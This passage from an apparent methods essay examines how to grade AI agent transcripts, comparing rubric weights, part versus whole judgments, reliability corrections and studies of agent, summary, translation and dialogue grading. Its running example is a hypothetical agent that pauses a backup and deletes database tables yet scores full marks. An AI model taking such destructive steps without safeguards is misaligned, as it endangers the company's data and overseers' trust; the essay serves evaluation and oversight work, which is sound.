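| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison. The 0.19 for faculty ratings is uncertain because it comes from only 23 students. Fitted weights did worse than equal weights in three of the four comparisons, and Dawes explains that they need at least 15 or 20 cases per factor to be worth using. For a rubric with five criteria, that is at least 75 to 100 runs whose true quality is already known. Most graders don't have that many, so equal weights are a sensible default.

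Much of a formula's advantage over expert judgment seems to come from its consistency. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2018) compared experts' assessments of job candidates with formulas that used random weights. Formulas that kept the same random weights for every candidate predicted better than the experts, who did about as well as formulas whose weights changed at random from candidate to candidate.

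Scores on different scales need standardizing before they are added, or a criterion marked out of 100 will outweigh one marked out of 5. This is usually done by subtracting the average score across all runs and dividing by the standard deviation. Adding the grades also makes sense only if a higher mark on each part points to a better run, whatever the marks on the other parts. The parts may interact as long as this holds. For example, the values of the ellipses depended on multiplying their features together, and equal weights still predicted them almost perfectly.

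The database run breaks this condition. Deleting the old tables is an achievement only if a backup exists, and is dangerous otherwise, but it earns a point either way. The author can fix this by giving the point only if a current backup exists. Dawes thinks people do this kind of work well, and it has to happen before anyone adds up the marks.

### Disputes about weights

People who agree on the criteria may still disagree about the weights. Dawes describes how Hammond and Adelman (1976) handled this when Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet. The two sides had been arguing about particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers which qualities mattered, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three qualities equally. They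 found a bullet with more stopping power than the existing one and a lower risk of injury, and the city council accepted it. Any choice of weights would have picked one of the same eight bullets, because each of the rest was clearly worse than some other bullet.

A company that grades agents can divide the work in the same way. Its managers decide how much downtime matters compared with lost data, and a database administrator marks what happened in the run.

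Moderate differences in weights often have little effect on how runs are ranked. If two criteria are uncorrelated and equally variable, doubling the weight of one gives scores that correlate at 0.80 with those from doubling the weight of the other. But even when the ranking of many runs changes little, the weights can greatly change one run's grade and decide whether it reaches the pass mark. In the example at the start, changing the weights halved the grade.

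Remus and Jenicke (1978) made a similar criticism of this research, objecting that correlations ignore how much harm each kind of mistake does. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve choosing the best of several options, so a good ranking is what matters. That is a fair answer for a company choosing between two agents, but it doesn't help much with accepting or rejecting a single migration, where wrongly accepting it could do far more harm than wrongly rejecting it. In that case, a formula for ordinary quality with a veto for severe faults seems safer than a weighted mean alone.

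### Parts first, overall judgement last

Judges can use a formula and keep their overall impression by scoring the parts first and then judging the whole. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed a procedure of this kind for decisions such as acquisitions. They based this *mediating assessments protocol* on research about job interviews.

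*The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, lists the protocol's main steps. Someone first divides the decision into separate assessments, which they need to do only once if the decision recurs. The assessors compare each case with similar ones where they can, keep the assessments as independent as possible, and review each one separately when they meet to decide. They use their intuition only after that. For a transcript, the judge might grade data safety by comparing the run with a few migrations that colleagues have already graded, grade the honesty of the report the same way, and then answer "Would you sign off this migration?"

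The idea goes back to 1955, when Kahneman was a lieutenant designing interviews for the Israeli army, as he describes in the Alliance for Decision Education's podcast episode *Deciding, Fast and Slow*. Interviewers had been talking to recruits until they had an impression of how good a soldier each would be. Kahneman told them to ask about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and to score each one before asking about the next. The interviewers resented this, and one complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after the sixth score and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

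Results from the field some months later showed that the new interview had clearly done better than the old one. To Kahneman's surprise, the closing judgement was as accurate as the average of the six scores and added information the average lacked, so the army included both in its final score. Kahneman was recalling this almost 70 years later, and he gives no figures.

A later study, *Making decisions from an interview* (Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 2000), used a large set of structured interviews and a measure of how each interviewee later performed. Combining the interviewers' ratings by formula predicted performance better than their overall judgements did, but using both was the most accurate. The two accounts differ on whether the overall judgement can match the formula, but in both the judgement was worth including.

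The order matters because people form impressions quickly. Kahneman explains that interviewers who start with an impression tend to spend the rest of the interview justifying it, and so learn little more. In an interview that the NZ Herald published, he said an essential purpose of the protocol was "to delay intuition".

A judge reading a transcript can only partly delay forming an overall opinion. Someone who reads 60 steps before marking anything will already have one, so it helps to mark each criterion as soon as the evidence for it is complete. If several judges have split the run between them, one person has to read all the part grades and the steps cited for them before giving the final judgement.

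### When the formula and the impression disagree

The database run scores 100 out of 100 on the rubric that leaves out backups, but a judge deciding whether to approve the migration might still say no.

Kahneman's advice on hiring supports using the formula. In a passage from his book quoted by Business Insider, he tells employers to hire the candidate with the highest total even if they like another one better, and to resist inventing "broken legs", meaning rare facts that overturn a formula's prediction. For example, someone who goes to the cinema every Friday probably won't go tonight if they broke a leg this morning. The missing backup is a real exception of this kind, but a judge who dislikes a grade can usually find something that looks like one.

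A judge can guard against this by leaving the part grades alone at first and writing down a reason that cites steps in the transcript. What to do next depends on the reason:

| Reason for the disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|
| A part grade is wrong | Correct it from the record and recalculate |
| The run has a serious fault that the rubric doesn't cover | Fail the run and add the fault to the rubric |
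| The judge is reacting to something the rubric already counts | Keep the formula's grade |
| The judge can't point to anything specific | Keep the formula's grade if the run is routine, and ask a second judge to read it if a mistake would be costly |

The army's use of the closing judgement doesn't contradict this advice, because that judgement was a regular part of every recruit's score, and an interviewer couldn't give it more weight for a favourite. A grader can also fix the closing judgement's weight in advance. If the part grades average 0.8, the closing judgement is 0.6 and the two count equally, the run gets 0.7. Averaging works for vague differences of opinion but not for disputes about facts. If the formula gives the database run 1 and the judge gives it 0, a company can't learn from the average of 0.5 whether its data is safe.

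Dawes also warns that making exceptions can be unfair. A university that admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent has to turn away someone with a higher score, who might have an equal talent that nobody looked for. For the same reason, a company that fails one migration over a missing backup should regrade the migrations it has already passed.

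## Checking whether part grades match overall quality

A company that improves its formula and regrades its old migrations still doesn't know whether the new grades are right. To find out, it has to grade some runs both whole and in parts, then compare both sets of grades with evidence from outside the grading.

### A test with separate judges

Suppose the company tests the two grading methods on 40 database migrations. One group of judges gives a single verdict on each of the first 20 runs and grades the other 20 in parts. A second group does the reverse, so every run receives both kinds of grade from different people. Because each group uses both methods, a difference between the methods is unlikely to come from one group having better judges. At least two people should grade each run by each method without conferring, so that the company can measure reliability.

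The outside standard can take several forms:

| Standard | How it would work for migrations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Someone edits sound transcripts so that, for example, the agent never restarts a job it paused | Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones |
| Later consequences | The company records which databases lost data or needed repairs in the following months | An unprotected database may stay lucky |
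| Expert consensus | Several experts study each run without a time limit and agree on a verdict | The experts may all miss the same fault |

Automated tests alone would be a poor standard, since METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass them.

With planted errors, the company knows which runs are bad and why. It should plant some errors that a judge can see in one step, such as deleting the wrong table, and others that a judge can see only by connecting distant steps, such as the missing backup. If every planted error were visible in one step, grading step by step would look better than it is.

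*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) describes a demanding test: a score for the agent's process must help predict later consequences even when the team already knows the run's outcome and cost. The study used model judges on runs in which agents wrote software tests. Scores from four smaller models added nothing measurable. Scores from a larger model did, although simple counts could supply most of the same information. The same test should apply to human part grades, because a company that already checks whether the new database works needs to know what it gains by paying for more detailed grades.

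Expert verdicts depend on what the experts are asked to judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new expert re-examined 30 runs that experts had marked as successful for *AgentRewardBench* and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot and chose one with a mobile screenshot. The new expert used different guidelines, so the original verdicts weren't necessarily careless. The company should therefore give its experts and its judges the same definition of success.

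The comparison should also record how long each method takes. If a whole-run verdict takes 45 minutes and part grades take 90, collecting two of each for 40 runs would take 180 hours. If the part graders find more faults, their extra time may be the reason. A fairer comparison would let the whole-run judges spend another 45 minutes rereading the run, or count the faults found per hour.

### Why one judge shouldn't give both grades

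Having the same person grade each run both ways would be cheaper, but the halo effect could then make the two grades match for reasons unrelated to quality.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that differences in quality between runs contribute 1 unit of variance to each grade. The judge's personal impression of the run contributes another 0.5, and random error contributes 0.5, for a total of 2. If different judges give the two grades, the grades have only quality in common:

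correlation with separate judges = 1 / 2 = 0.50

If one judge gives both, they also share that judge's impression:

correlation with the same judge = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

Even if all 40 runs were equally good, and grades varied only because of impressions and random error, one judge's two sets of grades would correlate at 0.5 / 1, or 0.50. A company could easily mistake this correlation for evidence that its part grades work.

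### Correcting for unreliable grades

Using separate judges creates a different problem, because random errors in their grades lower the correlation between the two sets. If the company knows how reliable each set is, it can estimate what the correlation would be without those errors.

Here reliability means the share of the variance in a set of grades that isn't random error. Random errors increase the variance of both sets, but if they are independent, they add nothing to the covariance, which measures how far the grades rise and fall together. The observed correlation is therefore too low by a known factor:

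observed correlation = corrected correlation × √(reliability of whole grades × reliability of part grades)

Suppose that the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. Then

corrected correlation = 0.60 / √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.60 / 0.69 ≈ 0.87

With these reliabilities, the expected correlation between the two sets would be at most 0.69 even if they measured exactly the same thing, so an observed 0.60 is close to the maximum.

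The company can estimate a method's reliability by correlating the grades that two judges gave the same runs using that method. If it uses the average of the two judges' grades, it needs the reliability of that average, which is higher. For two equally reliable judges whose grades correlate at 0.6, the average has a reliability of (2 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6), or 0.75.

The correction fails if one judge gave both grades. In the model above, two judges who use the same method correlate at 0.50, so each method has a reliability of 0.5. With separate judges, the corrected correlation is 0.50 / 0.5 = 1, which is right because both methods measure the same quality in that model. With one judge for both, it is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, which is impossible for a correlation.

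The correction also increases uncertainty. With 40 runs, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.77. Dividing by 0.69 raises the correlation to 0.87 and widens the interval to about 0.51 to 1.11, before allowing for any error in the reliabilities. With a test this small, the corrected value is only a rough estimate.

The corrected figure shows whether the two methods measure the same quality. The company's actual grades still contain the errors, though, so even a high corrected figure doesn't mean it can replace one method with the other today.

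A high correlation can also hide a serious fault. Suppose that part grades have a standard deviation of 15 points and equal the whole-run grades for 99 runs out of 100. The last run has an average part grade, but its whole-run grade is 40 points lower because of a missing backup. The correlation is still 0.97. The company should therefore closely read the runs with the largest gaps between the two grades.

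### Studies of agent runs

No published study appears to have had one group of people grade whole agent runs and another group grade the same runs in parts. The graders in *iOSWorld* gave both kinds of grade to the same runs, and Jang and colleagues used those grades mainly to check a model judge.

Rosset and colleagues came nearer to the comparison. They hired annotators to judge 106 runs in which an agent carried out tasks on websites. At least two people judged each run after practising on ten others. They decided whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and whether its process was sound, and they also scored the run against a rubric. The table shows how well two annotators agreed:

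| What the annotators judged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Outcome, success or failure | 0.57 |
| Process, success or failure | 0.45 |
| Rubric score for the process, with 0.8 or more as a pass | 0.36 |

Only the last two rows are relevant to whole and part grading, because both concern the process. They suggest that scoring a rubric didn't make people agree more. But the 0.8 cut-off exaggerates small differences by counting scores of 0.79 and 0.81 as a disagreement. The rubric scores themselves correlated at 0.62 and differed by 0.21 on average. The same people gave all three grades, so even a close match between one annotator's grades wouldn't show that the methods agree.

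The annotators then read a model judge's verdict and reasoning, and could change their minds. They changed 34 outcome judgements, about one in six, and 31 of these went from success to failure. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met the user's conditions. The annotator explained that the agent had set all the right filters, so they had trusted its answer and misjudged the whole run, but the search results included a cheaper car than the one it chose.

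Rosset and colleagues didn't independently check who was right about each changed judgement, so some annotators may have deferred to the model. They say agreement on outcomes improved slightly after this stage. Disagreements fell from 22 runs to 18, but kappa also fell, from 0.57 to 0.53, probably because annotators now passed fewer runs, which made agreement by chance more likely.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) compared human part grades with outcome scores. Agents analysed microscope images from 16 published biological studies, and software scored most of their results against the studies' own data. Separately, an expert cell biologist graded 20 of the runs on criteria such as choice of method and quality control, judging 1,085 rubric items in total. The expert's scores had almost no correlation with the outcome scores (−0.03).

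Twenty runs are too few to show that the two are unrelated, since the 95% confidence interval extends from about −0.47 to 0.42. The rubric was also meant to assess how the agent worked, independently of the final number. When a model judge applied it to 282 runs, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the outcome. This fell to 0.09 without the runs whose outcome scores were close to zero. A rubric like this may help a biologist judge whether the work is easy to follow and check, but it shouldn't replace a test of whether the answer is correct.

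The same study shows that agreement on the parts doesn't guarantee agreement on the total. The expert and the model gave the same mark to 87% of the items that both decided, with a kappa of 0.67, but their total scores for the 20 runs correlated at only 0.54. When most runs pass a similar share of the items, a few different marks can change their order. A company that reports how well judges agree on criteria should also report how well they agree on the total score.

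Grades for single steps have similar problems. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one annotator with a software engineering background looked for the mistake in 40 runs without knowing which had failed. The researchers compared the annotator's labels with the agent's estimated chance of success at each point in the run. The annotator avoided flagging successful runs, but in the failed runs, most of the labels fell where the chance of success had already dropped or wasn't changing. The annotator could apparently tell that something was wrong without finding the step that mattered.

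The agent's chance of success is an imperfect standard because it depends on what counts as success. If the only requirement for the database run is a working application, pausing the backup doesn't lower the agent's chances.

Step grades can also reflect how clearly an agent describes its work. In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), people evaluated agents that write research reports. GPT Researcher ranked first on outcomes but received the lowest share of upvotes for its steps. The paper suggests this was because its step descriptions were often brief, abstract and loosely ordered. Before comparing two agents by their step grades, a grader should check that both show their steps in similar detail.

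Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) marked bad steps in successful runs and good steps in failed ones. Their labels show that mismatches exist, but not how common they are, because the annotators were looking for them.

*DEER* (2025) also provides some evidence on finished work, comparing model judges' scores for 45 research reports with two expert ratings of each. The models matched the experts fairly well when they gave an overall score or used a few broad dimensions. The match got worse when the researchers split the rubric into many small items, and was best when they added expert guidance for each task. If human judges behave the same way, an expert's note about what usually goes wrong is more useful than a longer list of criteria.

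### Summaries graded clause by clause

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, made a more direct comparison, though with summaries instead of agent runs. Their material was 120 summaries, written by people or models, of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. Three annotators rated how faithful each summary was to its source as a whole. For the same summaries, three annotators marked every clause as supported by the source or not, and the score was the share of supported clauses. The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale, where a lower number means closer agreement:

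| Material | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with some copying by models blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Clause grading roughly halved the spread on average, but some of the gain comes from the difference in scales. If an annotator changes their mind about one clause out of 20, the score moves by 5 points. Annotators rated whole biomedical summaries on a five-point scale, where one step is worth at least 20 points. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary ratings from an earlier study, so different people gave the two kinds of grade. This avoids the problem of one judge giving both, but differences between the annotators may have affected the spread.

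A small spread doesn't prove that grades are accurate either. Krishna and colleagues found that both methods ranked the sources of the summaries in the same order, for example with human writers ahead of both models on the stories. This is reassuring about averages, but it is little evidence that the two methods agree on a single summary, and someone grading one migration needs a grade they can trust for that particular case.

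They also tested annotators with planted errors. They changed names or added negations in 50 clauses and adjusted the rest of each summary to stay consistent. They then mixed the altered clauses with 50 unchanged ones. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, taking a median of 41 seconds per clause. Highlighting relevant passages in the source made almost no difference to their accuracy.

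Although the clauses were short, nearly all of the five annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source first to follow the plot and work out who or what a passage referred to. Without highlights, the first five clauses took 116 seconds each, much longer than the later ones, probably because annotators were still learning the material. People grading parts of a transcript would also need this time at the start, and if six people divided the run, each might need it.

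Krishna and colleagues then tried to save work by using only some of the clause judgements. When they used a random half, the ranking of the summaries correlated with the ranking from all the judgements at a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40%. For biomedical summaries, scores based on 30% of the clauses or fewer varied more between annotators than ratings of the whole summary.

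These taus are high partly because the half score uses some of the same judgements as the full score. Different people would have to produce the two scores to show how well a half score matches an independent full grade.

Sampling is also a poor way to look for a rare fault. If a judge reads a random half of the database run's 60 steps, there is only about a 25% chance that both step 12 and step 47 will be among them:

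(30 / 60) × (29 / 59) ≈ 0.25

Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial grading may not work well for summaries with very few errors, though the summaries they studied had many. A company could reasonably sample steps to estimate how often an agent repeats itself, but not to decide whether the company's data is safe.

The finding that applies best to agent transcripts is that people agree more closely when each question is short and can be answered from the record, such as "Did the row counts match?" But unlike a clause in a summary, a step such as pausing the backup can't be judged on its own.

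### Errors marked in translations

Researchers who evaluate translations face a similar choice between rating a passage and marking its errors. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors with the full document available, and collected ratings on a seven-point scale from professionals and crowd workers. The annotations cover more than 100,000 segments translated from English into German or from Chinese into English.

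Crowd workers' ratings correlated weakly with the scores based on marked errors. This doesn't prove that marking errors is more accurate than rating, because the marked errors served as the standard. The crowd workers were also less expert than the translators, so the weak correlation could reflect the difference in method, in expertise, or both.

*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement scores of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English between pairs of error annotators in that study. It calls these significantly better than the scores for two kinds of scalar rating. Even so, professionals who mark errors evidently disagree quite often.

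The method produces a score by giving each error a weight. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) follows Freitag and colleagues in counting 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. It uses this method for its main results but uses scalar ratings for its secondary experiments because those ratings are cheaper and faster.

Marking only the errors suits transcripts well. Most of the database run's 60 steps are routine, so a judge who marks errors writes down one fault instead of 60 grades. The translation weights are less suitable, because if the missing backup counts as one major error, a run with six badly named files scores worse than the run that left the company's data unprotected. A company would need a much larger weight for such faults, or a veto.

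Translation errors also usually have a location, such as a mistranslated word, whereas two judges might attach the missing backup to different steps. Annotation software for transcripts should let a judge mark two steps as part of one error, so that these judges don't appear to disagree.

### Conversations rated turn by turn

A conversation is more like an agent transcript than a translation is, because later turns can repair earlier ones or make them worse. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) collected 1,131 conversations in which 51 users asked for information and other people played the search system. The users rated each turn and then the whole conversation. Three outside readers then read each conversation in full and gave the same ratings from the user's point of view.

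The users' ratings are an outside standard for checking the readers' ratings. The table measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance when there are more than two judges. All rows except the first reduce the five grades to "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

| | Whole conversation | Single turns |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' agreement, five grades | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Readers' agreement, two grades | 0.17 | 0.28 |
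| The same after two rounds of revision | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| User agreed when all readers had originally agreed | 91% | 90% |
| User sided with the single reader after an original 2–1 split | 36% | 34% |

Readers at first agreed more about individual turns than about whole conversations, but the difference disappeared after they reconsidered their ratings. When readers were unanimous, their ratings predicted the user's opinion equally well for turns and for whole conversations. The same readers rated the turns and then the whole conversation, so the experiment can't show how people would rate a conversation without first rating its turns.

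Users often sided with the single reader, which is a reason not to settle every disagreement by majority vote. For whole conversations, Chu and colleagues also had the three readers meet and discuss their ratings, which raised kappa to 0.96. Discussion is meant to produce agreement, so the higher kappa isn't evidence that the readers had become more accurate. A lone reader with a low rating was more likely to persuade the others than one with a high rating, probably because they could point to something unsatisfactory.

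Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared the two methods by their ability to distinguish chatbots. In one method, people chatted with a pair of bots and chose the better reply at each turn. In the other, they read two finished conversations and chose the bot they would prefer to talk to. The table shows how often the bot that the researchers expected to be better won:

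| Difference between the bots | Turn by turn | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| With or without training on conversations | 93% | 70% |
| Longer or shorter replies | 74% | 77% |
| Larger or smaller model | 49% | 56% |

The two methods took similar amounts of work, averaging 5.7 hours per comparison for the first and 6.0 for the second. Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsensical replies stand out to someone taking part in the conversation, while subtler differences may show only across a whole conversation. They caution that three pairs of bots are too few to confirm this.

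A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a method is more accurate, because the percentages measure agreement with what the researchers expected. The researchers also ignored the first turn and counted which side won most of the remaining turns, which generally raised the turn-by-turn percentages. The people who chose replies also saw different conversations from the people who compared finished ones. The study does support planting several kinds of fault in a test, because the better method may depend on the fault.

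Other studies have tried to predict the overall rating from the turn ratings. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that the average turn rating correlated reasonably well with outside readers' overall ratings, but not with users' overall ratings. The readers could reread the text, while the users had to remember a spoken conversation. People who grade agent transcripts are also outside readers, so average part grades may match their overall verdicts better than they match the verdict of the client who uses the result.

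*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) examined conversations in which a system makes suggestions. The conversation was satisfactory overall 96% of the time when a reply was relevant, and 43% of the time when it wasn't. Users can forgive an irrelevant reply if the system later offers something useful. A company can't forgive deleted data as easily, so one bad step in a migration may be a much better sign of how the whole run went than one bad reply is of how a conversation went.

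In all three of these dialogue studies, later turns had more influence on the overall rating. Smith and colleagues suspect that people remember recent turns better. They also warn that having the same workers rate the turns and the conversation may have linked the two sets of ratings. Later turns may also deserve more weight. In the study of suggestions, whether the system made a successful suggestion in the final turn mattered more than what came before, which is reasonable if the user wanted a good suggestion.

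This makes it risky to choose weights for steps by how well they predict judges' overall verdicts. If the judges of past migrations paid most attention to the final report, the formula would give the report the most weight too, and its grades would closely match theirs while missing the same faults. The company should instead choose the weights using planted errors or later consequences, then test them on runs it didn't use to choose them.
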